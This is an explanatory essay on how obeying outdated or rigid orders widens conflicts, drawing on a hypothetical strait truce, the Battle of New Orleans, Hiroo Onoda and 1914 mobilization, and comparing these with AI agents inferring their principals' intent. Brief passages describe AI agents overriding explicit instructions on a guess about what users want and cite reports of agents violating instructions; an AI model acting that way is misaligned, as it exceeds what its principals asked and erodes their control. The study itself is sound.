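# Literal execution of outdated or rigid orders as a cause of escalation

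## How an outdated order can widen a conflict

Escalation is a rise in the violence, scope or stakes of a conflict. Governments often escalate on purpose, to win or to frighten the other side, but a conflict can also grow because a soldier, an official or a machine carries out an order after the reasons for it have gone. A government may have signed a truce, or the enemy may have left, but whoever holds the order has not received the news or does not act on it.

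In a hypothetical case, two states dispute a strait. On Monday, one of them gives the captain of a patrol boat a written order to fire on any boat that crosses a line between two buoys. At noon on Thursday, the two governments sign a truce that lets fishing boats from the far shore cross the line. At four o'clock that afternoon, a boat crosses it, and the captain opens fire.

The government here is the principal, meaning the person, government or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The captain is the agent, who carries out the principal's orders. A program or an AI system can also be an agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that in law, where these terms come from, the relationship begins once the agent agrees to act under the principal's control, and the agent's "actual authority" is authority to do what the principal has indicated. Written instructions may not cover everything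 an agent has authority to do. For example, a principal who wants a package mailed overnight may set a limit of $100 and a deadline of 10 a.m. without naming a carrier, in which case the agent chooses one.

The captain does not take orders from the people in the fishing boat, but what happens to them still matters. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, similarly distinguishes between people whose instructions the model should weigh and people whose interests it should weigh.

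Whether an act escalates a conflict depends on the limits that the parties think are in force at the time. On Wednesday, the captain's shots would have been just one of many exchanges of fire, but on Thursday they break a truce. The fishermen have heard about the truce and assume that the captain has too, so they report an ambush. The commander on the far shore cannot know which messages the captain has received and assumes that the capital ordered the shooting, so the shore gunners fire back.

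Strategists would call the captain's shots accidental escalation because her government didn't want them, even though her crew fired on purpose. A rival can try to deter deliberate escalation with threats, but threatening this government achieves little because it never chose to fire. The shore guns' reply is deliberate, however, so one boat's mistake can lead both governments to adopt escalation as policy.

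The captain's action was literal execution: doing what the words of an order or plan say, without asking whether the principal would still want it. By Thursday afternoon she had a stale order, one that the principal has withdrawn, or would withdraw if aware of the present facts, but that the agent still holds. The alternative is intent inference, which means acting on an estimate of what the principal wants now, based on the order and other evidence. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) cites an early example in computing, the "Do What I Mean" systems of 1970, which tried to act on a user's intent rather than on the literal order.

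*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) breaks the process into steps for a machine that works with a human handler. The machine has standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe. It works out what the handler currently wants, which may change over time, and infers how the handler plans to get it. It then checks whether that plan fits both the standing goals and the current ones. If it finds a conflict, it considers what to do, which the paper calls mediation.

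The captain's standing goal might be to protect her country's shipping without starting a larger war. Her current aim is to keep armed boats out, and her plan is to open fire at the line. The check is to compare Thursday's situation with Monday's. If she has picked up any sign of a truce, opening fire may no longer fit, and mediation could mean calling headquarters or holding fire until the boat is close enough to search.

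### The two opposite errors

An agent that infers what its principal wants can infer wrongly. Suppose that on Monday, when the order is fresh, the captain decides that her government really wants the far shore's boats gone for good, and she sinks them at their moorings, which nobody asked her to do. Or suppose she decides that peace must be close and lets through a boat full of commandos. The second guess is gentler, but in both cases she goes beyond what her principal wants because of a guess. On Thursday she makes the opposite error by obeying an order her principal no longer wants carried out.

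Askell and colleagues describe the same two errors in a low-stakes setting when they ask their model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so giving only one would take the request too literally. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten, so changing the content would take the request too liberally.

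Correcting one error can cause the opposite error. If a navy punishes captains for firing under an outdated order, others will hesitate when the order is still valid, and some of them will let enemy commandos through.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts failures that users reported after delegating tasks to AI agents. Its categories are a poor guide to whether agents more often follow outdated instructions or override instructions based on a guess about what the user wants. Violations of explicit instructions accounted for 863 reports (13.0%), departures from an expected or agreed course for another 763 (11.5%), and failures to adapt when circumstances changed for 35 (0.5%). But an agent can break an instruction through incompetence, without guessing what the user wanted, and a user whose agent faithfully carried out an outdated instruction may blame the instruction and never complain.

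### Four situations that look alike

A patrol that fires during a truce looks the same to the other side whatever the reason. There are at least four possible reasons, and accounts of obedience gone wrong often conflate them. They differ in what the agent knew, and therefore in how much inferring the intent behind the order could have helped.

News of a change may not reach the captain in time because her radio has failed or the dispatch is on a slow ship, as when British and American armies fought at New Orleans after their negotiators had signed a peace. Sometimes nobody has sent any news, because the captain is the first to see that the boat is full of refugees. In either case she has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the age of the order, silence where there used to be gunfire, or a boat that crosses in daylight with its nets out. She can act on her best guess at what her government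 wants now and check with headquarters if she can reach it. Askell and colleagues ask much the same of their model, but they limit the guess to what its principals currently want, excluding conclusions they have yet to reach. Under that limit, the captain could hold fire because she thinks peace has come, but not merely because she thinks it would be wise.

A quiet night is only indirect evidence that fighting has ended, since it may also come before an attack. A commander who cannot check whether her orders are still current can still prefer actions that she can reverse. She could correct a mistake after firing a flare, for example, but not after putting a shell through a ship's hull. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, includes a preference for reversible approaches among the considerations for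 models that act in the world. Treaty law puts part of the burden on those who give the orders. Article 38 of the regulations annexed to the Hague convention *War on Land* (1907) requires the parties to an armistice to notify their troops in good time, and hostilities stop on notification or on a date that the parties have fixed.

In other cases the news arrives, but the agent does not believe it. A voice on the radio tells the captain that there is a truce and that she must hold her fire. This is a revocation notice, a message telling the agent that an order or permission no longer holds. An enemy who wanted to slip boats across the line would send the same words. Hiroo Onoda, the Japanese lieutenant who kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974, took such messages for tricks. The captain lacks authentication, a way of checking that a message comes from her principal. Without it, she has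 to infer how likely the message is to be true from everything else she can see, and consider how much harm would follow from wrongly believing or wrongly ignoring it.

Askell and colleagues propose that their model should be warier of unverified messages like this when they would unlock behaviour than when they call for more caution. The model can simply follow an unverified instruction not to swear, as it would if an ordinary user had asked. This reasoning applies only partly to the strait. Following a forged instruction not to swear does almost no harm, whereas holding fire because of a forged order could lose the captain her ship. The reasoning applies better to an intermediate step such as ordering the boat to stop at a distance.

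An agent may also believe the news but think the plan can't be changed. If, for example, the patrol boat is one of twelve moving to a timetable, a convoy may lose its cover when the captain leaves her station. This is a rigid plan, one whose steps depend on one another so closely that changing it midway is disruptive or thought impossible. The mobilization schedules of 1914 are the usual example. The captain already knows what her government wants, so a better estimate of its wishes would add little. She can instead separate the steps other people depend on from those they don't. She may have to hold her station, but she can do that without shooting. She can also tell headquarters what stopping would disrupt, so that the people entitled to make the choice can make it.

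Askell and colleagues compare their model to a surgeon with doubts, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through, because an unfinished action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. If so, the captain's inference is most useful before the boats sail, which is also when the captain has the least reason to think that anything has changed.

Finally, the principal may have foreseen the change and told the agent to continue. Her government might have warned the captain in Monday's order that she would hear talk of a truce, and told her to keep firing until the flagship sent a recall signal. If she fires on Thursday, her order may not be outdated, since her government had already considered the case, perhaps because it expected forged cease-fires, and decided what she should do. An agent that infers intent will mostly act as an obedient one would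 here, because the warning is strong evidence of what the principal wants. It can still ask whether the principal had this change in mind. A government that was thinking of rumours may not have thought of a truce that both heads of state read out on the radio.

A navy that wants to prevent the next incident has to know which of these problems it has. A better radio helps a captain who has heard nothing, but one who suspects that the enemy is sending the messages needs a code word. Neither would help with the timetable, and if the government meant what it wrote about the recall signal, the order itself needs changing.

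### The newest order and the oldest plan

People use the word "rigid" for two habits that look the same until the orders change. Some officers obey the newest order without judging it. Such an officer who starts firing on Monday will stop when a cease-fire order arrives on Thursday, and would start again on Friday if told to. Other officers keep to the oldest plan, and will go on firing all week despite the cease-fire order.

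Formal work on obedience can easily blur the difference between following the latest order and following an outdated one. Milli and colleagues compare a robot that infers what a human wants with one they call "blindly obedient". At step n, the robot has seen a history h of situations and orders, (s₁, o₁) to (sₙ, oₙ). The blindly obedient policy is π(h) = oₙ, which means the robot follows the human's latest order regardless of what came before. An agent that kept to the oldest order would follow π(h) = o₁. A proof that inference beats blind obedience in this sense therefore compares inference with an agent that stops when told to stop. It does not directly measure how much better either would do than a captain who still follows Monday's order after hearing of Thursday's.

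Obeying the newest order is also difficult because the newest order an agent has received may not be the newest its principal has given. With a dead radio, the two kinds of officer behave identically. It can be unclear, too, what counts as an order. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes OpenAI's rules for instructions of equal authority, which put explicit instructions before implicit ones, and then later ones before earlier ones. On Thursday, the captain with the dead radio has an explicit order from Monday and a handful of newer hints. Under these rules he would follow Monday's order, because explicitness is considered before recency.

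The April 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) offers a way around this for some instructions by classing them as guidelines, which context, background knowledge or a user's history can override even if nobody says so. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A government could similarly mark in advance which orders circumstances may override, though it is not obvious whether an order to open fire would be one of them.

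A later instruction does not always override an earlier one. Askell and colleagues give the later one precedence in general, but they note that a user can set up a game early in a conversation that determines how the model should treat later instructions. The order about the recall signal likewise determines how a captain should treat later orders. If she ignores Thursday's radio message because Monday's order told her to ignore everything except the flagship, she is following her government's own rule about which new orders count, even though she looks like she is clinging to the oldest plan.

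### The question, and what could answer it

An agent that infers its principal's intent may calm a conflict that obedience would widen, but in other cases obedience may be less likely to escalate it. Several kinds of evidence help show when each is true, and they are useful for different purposes.

A well-documented case from a war or nuclear alert can establish that a message went astray and what the officer did next, but not how often such things happen. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* warns that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorization. But an outdated order can also widen a war already under way, and the rarity of accidental outbreaks does not show how often that happens.

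The record is even thinner for nuclear crises. RAND researchers analysed three crises and conflicts between nuclear-armed major powers. In a passage quoted by the news site OODA Loop, they concede that their cases are not a comprehensive sample of the ways such a confrontation can escalate or de-escalate. There has never been a major war between nuclear-armed states to compare these cases with.

Formal models, by contrast, show exactly what follows from a set of assumptions, but not what anybody did. Milli and colleagues prove that, in their model, a robot with a correct picture of the human does at least as well on average by acting on what it infers the human wants as by obeying. They also find that a robot may be better off obeying if its picture leaves out something the human cares about. No proof can establish whether a given captain or program has the right picture. Strategic theory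 can likewise explain why a principal might want an order carried out regardless of circumstances, but it cannot show that any particular government reasoned that way.

Military manuals, treaties and the rules that AI developers write for their models are evidence of what institutions ask of agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec is partly a target that its models do not yet fully meet, and the same could be said of most army field manuals and the soldiers they cover.

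Records of automated systems come closer to behaviour. A trading program or a coding agent can leave a time-stamped log of which instruction it had and when it acted, which is a fuller record than most battles leave. But these systems do not act under fire, and a bad trade is different from a broken truce. In crisis simulations with language models, experimenters can change one line of an order, run the same crisis many times and count how often it escalates, which historians cannot do with July 1914. The count describes the models and scenario that the experimenters chose, and applying it to an officer in an armed confrontation requires further argument.

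## Fighting on after a peace: New Orleans and Hiroo Onoda

The two best-known stories of soldiers who fought on after a peace are the Battle of New Orleans, in January 1815, and Hiroo Onoda's twenty-nine years in the hills of a Philippine island. The armies at New Orleans had not heard of the peace, but the British general had instructions to keep fighting even if he did. Onoda received news of the peace many times and decided that it was a trick, though people usually tell both as stories about slow news.

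### New Orleans

The War of 1812, between Britain and the United States, was in its third year when negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent, in Belgium, on 24 December 1814. Fifteen days later, on 8 January 1815, Major-General Sir Edward Pakenham attacked New Orleans with some 5,400 British troops. About 4,000 Americans under Andrew Jackson held a fortified line along a canal, and the British had to cross 650 yards of open ground to reach it. Pakenham rode forward to encourage his men and was mortally wounded. Two of his generals were also wounded, and a third called off the attack. Britain lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured that day, and the Americans fewer than a hundred.

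Britain and the United States were still legally at war when these men died. The introduction to the US National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* repeats the popular version, dating Jackson's victory "after the official peace", but the treaty printed further down the same page contradicts it. Under Article 1, hostilities were to cease "as soon as this Treaty shall have been ratified by both parties", that is, once both governments had formally consented to what their negotiators had signed. Britain ratified it within days, but the document then had to cross the Atlantic. Klein (2015), in *6 Myths About the Battle of New Orleans*, dates its arrival in Washington to 14 February and the Senate's unanimous vote to 16 February. The National Park Service's *The Treaty of Ghent* gives 15 February for the vote and 18 February for the end of the war. On any of these dates, the war continued for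 more than five weeks after the battle.

So neither government had withdrawn its orders to fight. Pakenham's order could still have been outdated if the British government would have stopped him had it known the situation in Louisiana.

The British government had considered the question two months before the signing. On 24 October 1814 Earl Bathurst, the minister responsible for the war, wrote Pakenham several letters, which The War of 1812 Magazine's *Instructions to Major-General Sir Edward Pakenham for the New Orleans Campaign* (2011) prints in full. In one, marked secret, he raised a case that earlier instructions had missed. Pakenham might hear during operations that negotiators had signed a preliminary peace in Europe and sent it to the American president, who might then refuse to ratify it. Bathurst therefore advised "that Hostilities should not be suspended until you shall have official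 information" of the ratification, which an authorised person would bring.

Like the patrol captain with orders to wait for the flagship's signal, Pakenham had been told in advance what his government wanted. If a very fast ship had reached him on 7 January with news of the signing, he would probably still have attacked the next morning, whether he was obeying his orders or inferring his government's wishes.

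Bathurst left Pakenham some room for judgement. Until official word came, Pakenham was to miss no chance of a "signal success", but he was not to expose his troops to serious loss "for an inconsiderable advantage". Whether New Orleans was worth a serious loss depended partly on terms he had never seen. Under Article 1, each side had to return almost all the territory it had taken, including anything it took after the signing. A general who knew this might have doubted that the city was worth losing a brigade, since Britain would hand it back within months.

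According to the National Park Service, the British kept fighting because they feared that the Americans would ask for changes to the treaty. The official who carried the British ratification across the Atlantic had instructions to stop hostilities only if the United States ratified the treaty unchanged, and continued attacks were meant to keep up the pressure. This explanation fits Bathurst's letter better, since he told Pakenham to treat the end of the war as doubtful. Closer attention to Bathurst's intent might have made Pakenham more cautious about a frontal assault, but it would hardly have led him to call off the campaign.

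Making the peace take effect on signature would not have saved the men at New Orleans, because the battle came 15 days after the signing and the treaty took 52 days to get from Ghent to Washington. The two armies would then have been fighting under orders that both governments had withdrawn, as the popular story claims. In fact, the war was still going on because the governments had decided to wait for ratification, so the treaty's slow crossing made no difference to the battle.

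After the defeat, the British fleet moved east along the coast, and on 8 February its troops attacked Fort Bowyer, at the entrance to Mobile Bay. According to Klein, thirteen British soldiers and one American died before the fort surrendered three days later. The British intended to take Mobile next but dropped the plan when news of the treaty arrived.

### A timetable for slow news

The negotiators at Ghent knew that ships on distant stations would go on capturing each other after the war ended. Article 2 required both governments to send orders to stop as soon as they ratified the treaty. It also set a period for each part of the world, and any ship captured after that period had to be returned to its owners.

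| Where the capture took place | Days allowed after ratification |
|---|---|
| Off the coast of North America, from 23° to 50° north | 12 |
| The rest of the North Atlantic, the British and Irish Channels, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 |
| The North Seas, the Baltic and the Mediterranean | 40 |
| The South Atlantic, as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 |
| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 |
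| The rest of the world | 120 |

An American captain who took a British merchant ship off Brazil on the fiftieth day could keep it, although the war was over, but if he took it on the seventieth day he had to give it back, even if he had not heard of the peace. Because only the place and date counted, no court had to decide what a captain had known or whether he should have believed it. The periods were in effect estimates of how long an order would take to arrive. They also gave each government a reason to send its orders quickly, since its captains could not keep what they took after the deadline.

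The rule covers only ships and cargoes. A government can return a ship in good order, but it can do nothing for a sailor who died in the capture.

The sloop USS *Peacock* left New York on 23 January 1815, three weeks before the treaty reached Washington, to raid British trade in the Indian Ocean. On 30 June she was in the Sunda Strait, off Java, flying a British flag as a disguise, when the *Nautilus*, a smaller East India Company brig, approached. The brig's commander, Lieutenant Charles Boyce, had just received official confirmation of the peace. According to the USS Constitution Museum (2015), he saw no threat in a ship under British colours and sent his master across in a boat with the news.

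The *Peacock*'s commander, Lewis Warrington, took prisoner the boat's crew and the crew of a second boat that came out from the shore. The prisoners told him that the war was over and that they could prove it with a proclamation by President Madison. Warrington hesitated, then hailed the *Nautilus* and ordered Boyce to haul down his flag. When Boyce refused, the *Peacock* opened fire. A grapeshot passed through Boyce's body above the hip, and a 32-pound ball smashed his knee. He later lost the leg. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *June 30*, a US Navy calendar of anniversaries, puts the killed and wounded on the *Nautilus* at fifteen.

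By then the treaty had been in force for more than four months. The ninety-day period that applied in the Sunda Strait, which lies south of the equator, had ended in mid-May, and even the longest period, 120 days, had passed. Warrington would have had to return the ship in any case, and he did so the next day, still insisting that he had been right. An American court of inquiry agreed with him.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War)*, Warrington suspected a ruse. He had some grounds for this, since he was flying a false flag himself, and a small ship that meets a larger enemy has good reason to lie about a peace. But Boyce had apparently taken the *Peacock* for a British ship when he sent his boat, and he had no motive to deceive his own side about the end of a war. The prisoners had also mentioned a document. Warrington could have demanded to see it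 and, because his ship was stronger, kept the *Nautilus* under his guns while he read it.

Instead, Warrington told Boyce to lower his flag, which was a poor test of whether the war had ended. Boyce refused, as he would have in peacetime, when he had no reason to surrender, but a proud officer might well have refused in wartime too.

The museum's account suggests instead that Warrington was determined to "have a little brush" with the British and acted to provoke one. If that is right, he used the old order mainly as cover for a fight he wanted, though Boyce could not have distinguished this from literal obedience. The court's verdict meant that an American captain could hear of a peace, decline to check the report, open fire and still keep a clean record.

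### An order with no ending

Bathurst had told Pakenham which message would end his orders and what sort of person would bring it, but Onoda's superiors told him neither.

Onoda was a second lieutenant in the Imperial Japanese Army and had trained at the Nakano School, which taught guerrilla warfare, espionage and intelligence work. He reached the Philippines in December 1944. According to Barnett, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi assigned a group of newly arrived commandos on 26 December and sent Onoda alone to Lubang, a small island southwest of Manila. Damn Interesting's *The Soldier Who Wouldn’t Quit* (2005) says his task was to lead the island's garrison in guerrilla warfare. American troops took Lubang at the end of February 1945, and Onoda withdrew into the interior.

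Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* (2015) quotes the instructions as Onoda remembered them. "You are absolutely forbidden to die by your own hand," an officer told him. The officer said the army would come back for him, whether it took three years or five. Until then, Onoda was to keep leading as long as he had one soldier left, even if they had to live on coconuts. The accounts disagree about who gave these instructions. Mike Dash History attributes them to Onoda's immediate superior, Damn Interesting to his division commander, and Barnett to Lieutenant General Akira Muto, the chief of staff of the army in the Philippines.

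Later summaries often describe the order as a ban on surrender. Langbart, in *Onoda of the Jungle*, a post for the US National Archives, writes that Onoda was not to surrender under any circumstances. But the words Onoda remembered forbid suicide and promise a rescue, without mentioning surrender or what he should do if Japan lost the war. Trefalt (2003), in *Japanese Army Stragglers and Memories of the War in Japan, 1950–1975*, points out that the army as a whole strongly discouraged surrender and gave its soldiers no plan for retreat or defeat. Onoda was to hold out until the army returned, but it ceased to exist soon after August 1945.

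### Leaflets, brothers and a radio

Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, and History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda* records that leaflets with the news fell on Lubang. About forty Japanese soldiers on the island surrendered in March 1946, but four stayed in the hills: Onoda, Corporal Shoichi Shimada, and Privates Kinshichi Kozuka and Yuichi Akatsu. Akatsu left the group and surrendered in 1950, and the authorities learned from him who the others were.

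Early in 1952 the three men fought a gun battle with the island's police, after killing at least two villagers in the preceding weeks. A former Japanese staff officer, Nobuhiko Jimbo, then flew over Lubang to urge them to come out. He dropped leaflets announcing Japan's surrender and letters from missing soldiers' families. He also shouted to the men in a mixture of Japanese and English to go down to the villages, flying so low that the wingtips nearly touched the trees. Nobody came down, and the police concluded that the men must have crossed to another island.

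On 7 May 1954 Onoda saw someone moving near the valley where he and his two companions were drying food, and he fired twice. The other party shot back. Shimada, who for some reason had stayed standing in full view, was shot in the head and died. Onoda assumed that an American search party had come for them. Many years later he realised that they were Filipino soldiers on a training exercise.

The shooting prompted a new search. Onoda's elder brother and Kozuka's younger brother went through the jungle calling to them through megaphones, and the searchers played old Japanese war songs on a gramophone. Onoda later said that he had heard the calls clearly and read the leaflets carefully. According to Trefalt's summary of Onoda's autobiography, he and Kozuka took the messages for forgeries because they were so good. The leaflets contained an uncanny amount of detail about their families, and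 the voices really did sound like their relatives. The two men concluded that the Americans were becoming more cunning, and that the Japanese army must be getting closer if the Americans were trying so hard to flush them out.

Onoda would presumably have taken a clumsy leaflet as a sign of forgery too. Calculating how far a message should shift a belief does little good if the listener expects a skilled enemy to produce exactly what a truthful brother would. His brother's voice could not persuade Onoda of anything, and each new search made him surer that the war was going on.

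Soldiers outside Lubang thought this way too. Two came home in 1952 after eight years on a cliff on Saipan, and one of them, in a Tokyo hospital, insisted that his own relatives were spies.

After another failed search in 1959, the Japanese government declared that Onoda and Kozuka had been dead for five years. It also agreed with the Philippine government to disregard further reports of stragglers on Lubang, partly because some earlier rumours had been false. No official party searched for the two men for thirteen years.

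In 1965 the two men acquired a transistor radio, which Onoda admitted looting, and could now hear news that was not addressed to them. *Au nom du Japon*, the French edition of Onoda's memoir (La Manufacture de livres), quotes a conversation about the broadcasts in which Kozuka remarked that the Americans were really good at faking them. Onoda agreed and said the Americans must be cutting out whatever they did not want the two men to hear and rebroadcasting the rest almost live. He admired their skill, since one small slip would reveal the deception.

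In October 1972 Onoda and Kozuka set fire to a field to distract farmers while they searched the farmers' bags for food. Police arrived sooner than they expected and shot Kozuka dead. Onoda escaped, and the largest search yet followed, lasting six months and using helicopters, loudspeakers and an advertising balloon. His brother, his sister and his 83-year-old father all came to Lubang to look for him, as did Taniguchi, the major who had given him his assignment in 1944, but he did not come out for any of them.

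### Suzuki and Taniguchi

Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old dropout, finally reached Onoda in February 1974. He had told friends he was going to look for Onoda, a panda and the Abominable Snowman. Suzuki pitched a tent on Lubang, and on the evening of the 20th Onoda watched him make a fire, then walked up to him carrying a rifle.

Onoda later wrote, in a passage that Mike Dash History quotes, that he might have shot Suzuki if Suzuki had not been wearing thick woollen socks with sandals, which Onoda thought no islander would do. Suzuki's polite Japanese then convinced him that the young man had grown up in Japan. News of his family had failed to persuade Onoda because a forger would have taken the trouble to find it out, but an intelligence officer probably would not have dressed an agent in woollen socks and sandals.

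Even so, Onoda accepted only that Suzuki was Japanese. When Suzuki told him the war was over, Onoda answered that it had not ended for him. They talked into the early morning, and Suzuki was surprised to find that Onoda had a radio and knew a good deal about the world. Onoda had read the newspapers that search parties left behind and knew that another soldier, Shoichi Yokoi, had come out of the jungle on Guam in 1972. He said he would surrender only if Taniguchi, his immediate superior, gave him the order in person.

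Suzuki took photographs home and later returned with Taniguchi. On 9 March Onoda stood to attention while Taniguchi formally ordered him to cease operations. Onoda stopped fighting and flew to Japan three days later.

### The people of Lubang

Mike Dash History puts the toll of Onoda's group at 30 islanders killed and 100 wounded over three decades. Trefalt gives more than 30 dead. In *Following Onoda's trail*, an article for a Philippine news site, Giolagon (2014) reports that islanders blamed the group for around 30 deaths. These figures may well come from the same source, and nobody seems to have published a complete list of the victims.

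Some of the deaths are documented. HistoryNet interviewed Mia Stewart, an Australian filmmaker whose mother grew up on Lubang. Stewart has collected at least six death certificates based on police reports. One of the dead was her great-uncle, Emelio Viaña. On 8 March 1961 he was drinking coffee at his farm with two teenage sons when shots hit him in the thigh and one of the boys in the leg. The sons dragged him to their boat and rowed for the nearest port, but he bled to death on the way. In 1964 Ayong Tagle lay down to rest during the rice harvest, two kilometres from town. His fellow workers fled when Onoda and Kozuka appeared, and one of them later found his headless body.

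Both men died during the years when the two governments had stopped looking. According to Trefalt, the Tokyo newspaper *Asahi* later accused the Japanese government of deliberately ignoring news agency reports in 1960 and 1962 that blamed stragglers for murder and assault on Lubang. Officials had reason to suspect that a Japanese soldier was still following a wartime order there, though they could not have been sure. Sending Taniguchi to order him to stop might have cost little more than the travel.

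Fear changed how people on the island lived. Giolagon describes farmers who lost cattle and who left fruit on the trees to avoid meeting the stragglers, and children whose parents warned them to keep out of the forest. Memories of the men differ. The Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* quotes a former village councillor who recalled that they were not atrocious when they plundered, but it also describes the bitterness of families who had lost relatives. A farmer present on the day of the surrender saw a widow in the crowd clutching a rock.

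Onoda's memoir, *No Surrender: My Thirty Year War*, leaves out the deaths Stewart has documented. Onoda described his and Kozuka's actions as guerrilla tactics. President Ferdinand Marcos pardoned him, and according to HistoryNet, no investigation followed.

The killings on the island did not lead to fighting between Japan and the Philippines, because both governments understood that the stragglers were acting on their own decision. Unlike the shore gunners in the patrol boat case, Philippine officials never thought that the other country's government had ordered the shooting. They knew that Japan's government wanted the men home, and they lent the searchers aircraft and armed escorts. Even in February 1952, when the two countries were arguing bitterly over war reparations, the *Manila Times* kept its reports on the stragglers separate from its reports on the negotiations.

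### Whether he knew

Onoda's account depends on his having sincerely believed that the war was still going on, and several people who dealt with him doubted that he did. The writer Shin Tsuda spent three months with him in 1974 as the ghostwriter of his memoir and later published his own book about him. *An Imaginary Hero*, a Searching for Onoda page raising money for an English edition of Tsuda's book, prints an excerpt. Tsuda had repeatedly questioned Onoda about what he knew of the defeat and found the explanation "full of contradictions". The same page reports that Tsuda's son remembers Onoda telling him that he had known the war was over. That claim deserves some caution because it is a son's recollection on a page raising money for the book. Tsuda's own doubts carry more weight because he had helped write the account he was disputing.

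Other Japanese veterans of Lubang were just as sceptical. At the launch of the memoir in Tokyo, some of them accused Onoda of making things up, and the hotel staff threw them out. One said that many Nakano graduates had surrendered at the proper time, and that Onoda must have been a terrible intelligence officer if he had needed thirty years to work out who had won.

Yokoi, the soldier on Guam, stayed in the jungle even though he had known since 1952 that the war was over. He thought the army would court-martial him as a deserter and probably execute him. Onoda had more to fear than Yokoi. He could count the farmers he had shot as casualties of a guerrilla campaign only if the war was still on. If it had ended in 1945, he had been killing civilians in peacetime, so every raid gave him another reason to hope that the leaflets were false.

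Trefalt, quoted in The Buzz's *Onoda, The Man Who Refused To Surrender*, suggests that Onoda might have found it easier to convince himself that he did not know the war was over. This explanation, which falls between sincerity and fraud, seems the most likely, although nobody can now test it. It would explain how he could follow the news on a radio and also admire how skilfully the Americans had faked it.

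### Whether he was a literalist

If Onoda's account of his beliefs is roughly true, he looks at first like an unusually clear case of literal execution. An officer told him to hold out until the army came back, and he did. He refused to stop on the word of his brother, his father or Japanese newspapers, then stopped the day an officer whose authority he accepted ordered him to. His reply to Suzuki, that the war had not ended for him, suggests he cared more about whether his order still stood than whether the war was over.

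But Onoda did not follow the wording of his orders very closely. The officer had spoken of three years or perhaps five, so a strict reader might have started asking questions in 1950. Onoda was to go on leading as long as he had one soldier, but he carried on alone for sixteen months after losing his last one in October 1972. He was also ordered to harass the occupying forces. The Philippines became independent in 1946, and the people he shot were mostly farmers, so he must have decided for himself that they were the enemy or its helpers.

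Onoda also spent much of those three decades working out what other people intended. He read every leaflet for signs of who had written it and why, had a theory about who edited the radio, and estimated how close the Japanese army was from how hard the Americans seemed to be trying. An agent that executes orders literally would not need to do any of this. Onoda was constantly inferring what Japan wanted, but he got it wrong because he assumed from the start that a clever enemy was forging the messages he received, and he fitted each new piece of evidence to that belief. He already thought about little else, so telling him to think harder about what Japan wanted would have achieved nothing.

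Onoda does seem to have been rigid on one point. He would take a new order only from Taniguchi, in person. Such a rule has some justification, since a soldier who walks out to any friendly voice is easy to capture, and the threat of forgery is one reason armies want some orders to be hard to cancel. But it was a badly designed form of authentication. The searchers seem not to have known exactly what Onoda required until he told Suzuki, and if Taniguchi had died before then, nobody could have met the condition. Taniguchi had been on the island during the search of 1972–73. Either Onoda did not recognise that he was there, or his presence was not enough without a formal order, or Onoda was not yet ready to stop. And by 1974 Taniguchi had no army to speak for, so confirming his identity could not confirm that he had any authority to give orders.

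Akatsu's choice is a useful comparison because he had lived on the same island, under Onoda's command, and had seen the same early leaflets. History Hit says he came to suspect that the war was over. He acted on that suspicion without proof or any special source of information, and was home more than twenty years before Onoda. Onoda called him a weakling in his memoir and a deserter elsewhere. He similarly said that the forty men who surrendered in 1946 had given up because they were hungry, but the men themselves remembered realising that the war had ended.

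Akatsu was right that the war was over, but surrendering was a gamble. If the war had still been on, he would have been taken prisoner and could have led the enemy to his comrades, which may be why Onoda judged him so harshly. Onoda, a lieutenant with men to protect, had some reason to ask for better evidence than a private who was tired of the jungle would.

Onoda could have waited for better evidence without continuing to shoot. He could have stayed in hiding, kept his rifle clean and watched the coast, as an intelligence officer might, while leaving the farmers alone. If the leaflets were forged, Japan would have given up only the damage his raids did, which was a few burnt rice stacks and dead cows. If they were genuine, Viaña and Tagle would have been spared, and probably Kozuka too, who died on a raid. Yokoi hid on Guam for about as long, a few miles from a major American air base.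 He lived on snails and lizards and, as far as anyone has recorded, did not attack the islanders.

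## Mobilization schedules in July and August 1914

The generals of 1914 told their governments that their mobilization schedules were too rigid to change, whereas Onoda could have stopped raiding farms on any morning without upsetting anyone else's plans. On the evening of 1 August, the German emperor tried to change Germany's schedule.

The crisis began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and France had an alliance with Russia. By the night of 4 August, all five countries were at war, as were Belgium and Britain.

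### Moving an army by rail

Most soldiers in the armies of continental Europe were reservists, men who had served for two or three years and gone home. When a government ordered mobilization, posters and telegrams told the reservists which depot to report to and on which day. There they collected boots and rifles and joined their regiments. Trains then took the units to the frontier, a stage that planners called deployment. Van Evera (1984) points out in *The Cult of the Offensive* that an army could multiply its strength in two weeks this way.

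A German army corps of some 40,000 men filled about 140 trains, and its supplies filled about 140 more. Between 2 and 18 August, about 2,150 trains crossed a single bridge at Cologne, roughly one every ten minutes. Staff officers spent most of each year working out where every train would be at every hour.

If a general sends one corps east to Posen when its timetable has it going west to Cologne, its trains need track that other trains are using. The coal, water, relief crews and ramps for unloading horses and guns are all along the wrong line. The corps's shells and bread, which travel separately, still go to Cologne. If the general redirects thirty corps at once, many of his troops may be stuck in sidings when the enemy's army arrives on time.

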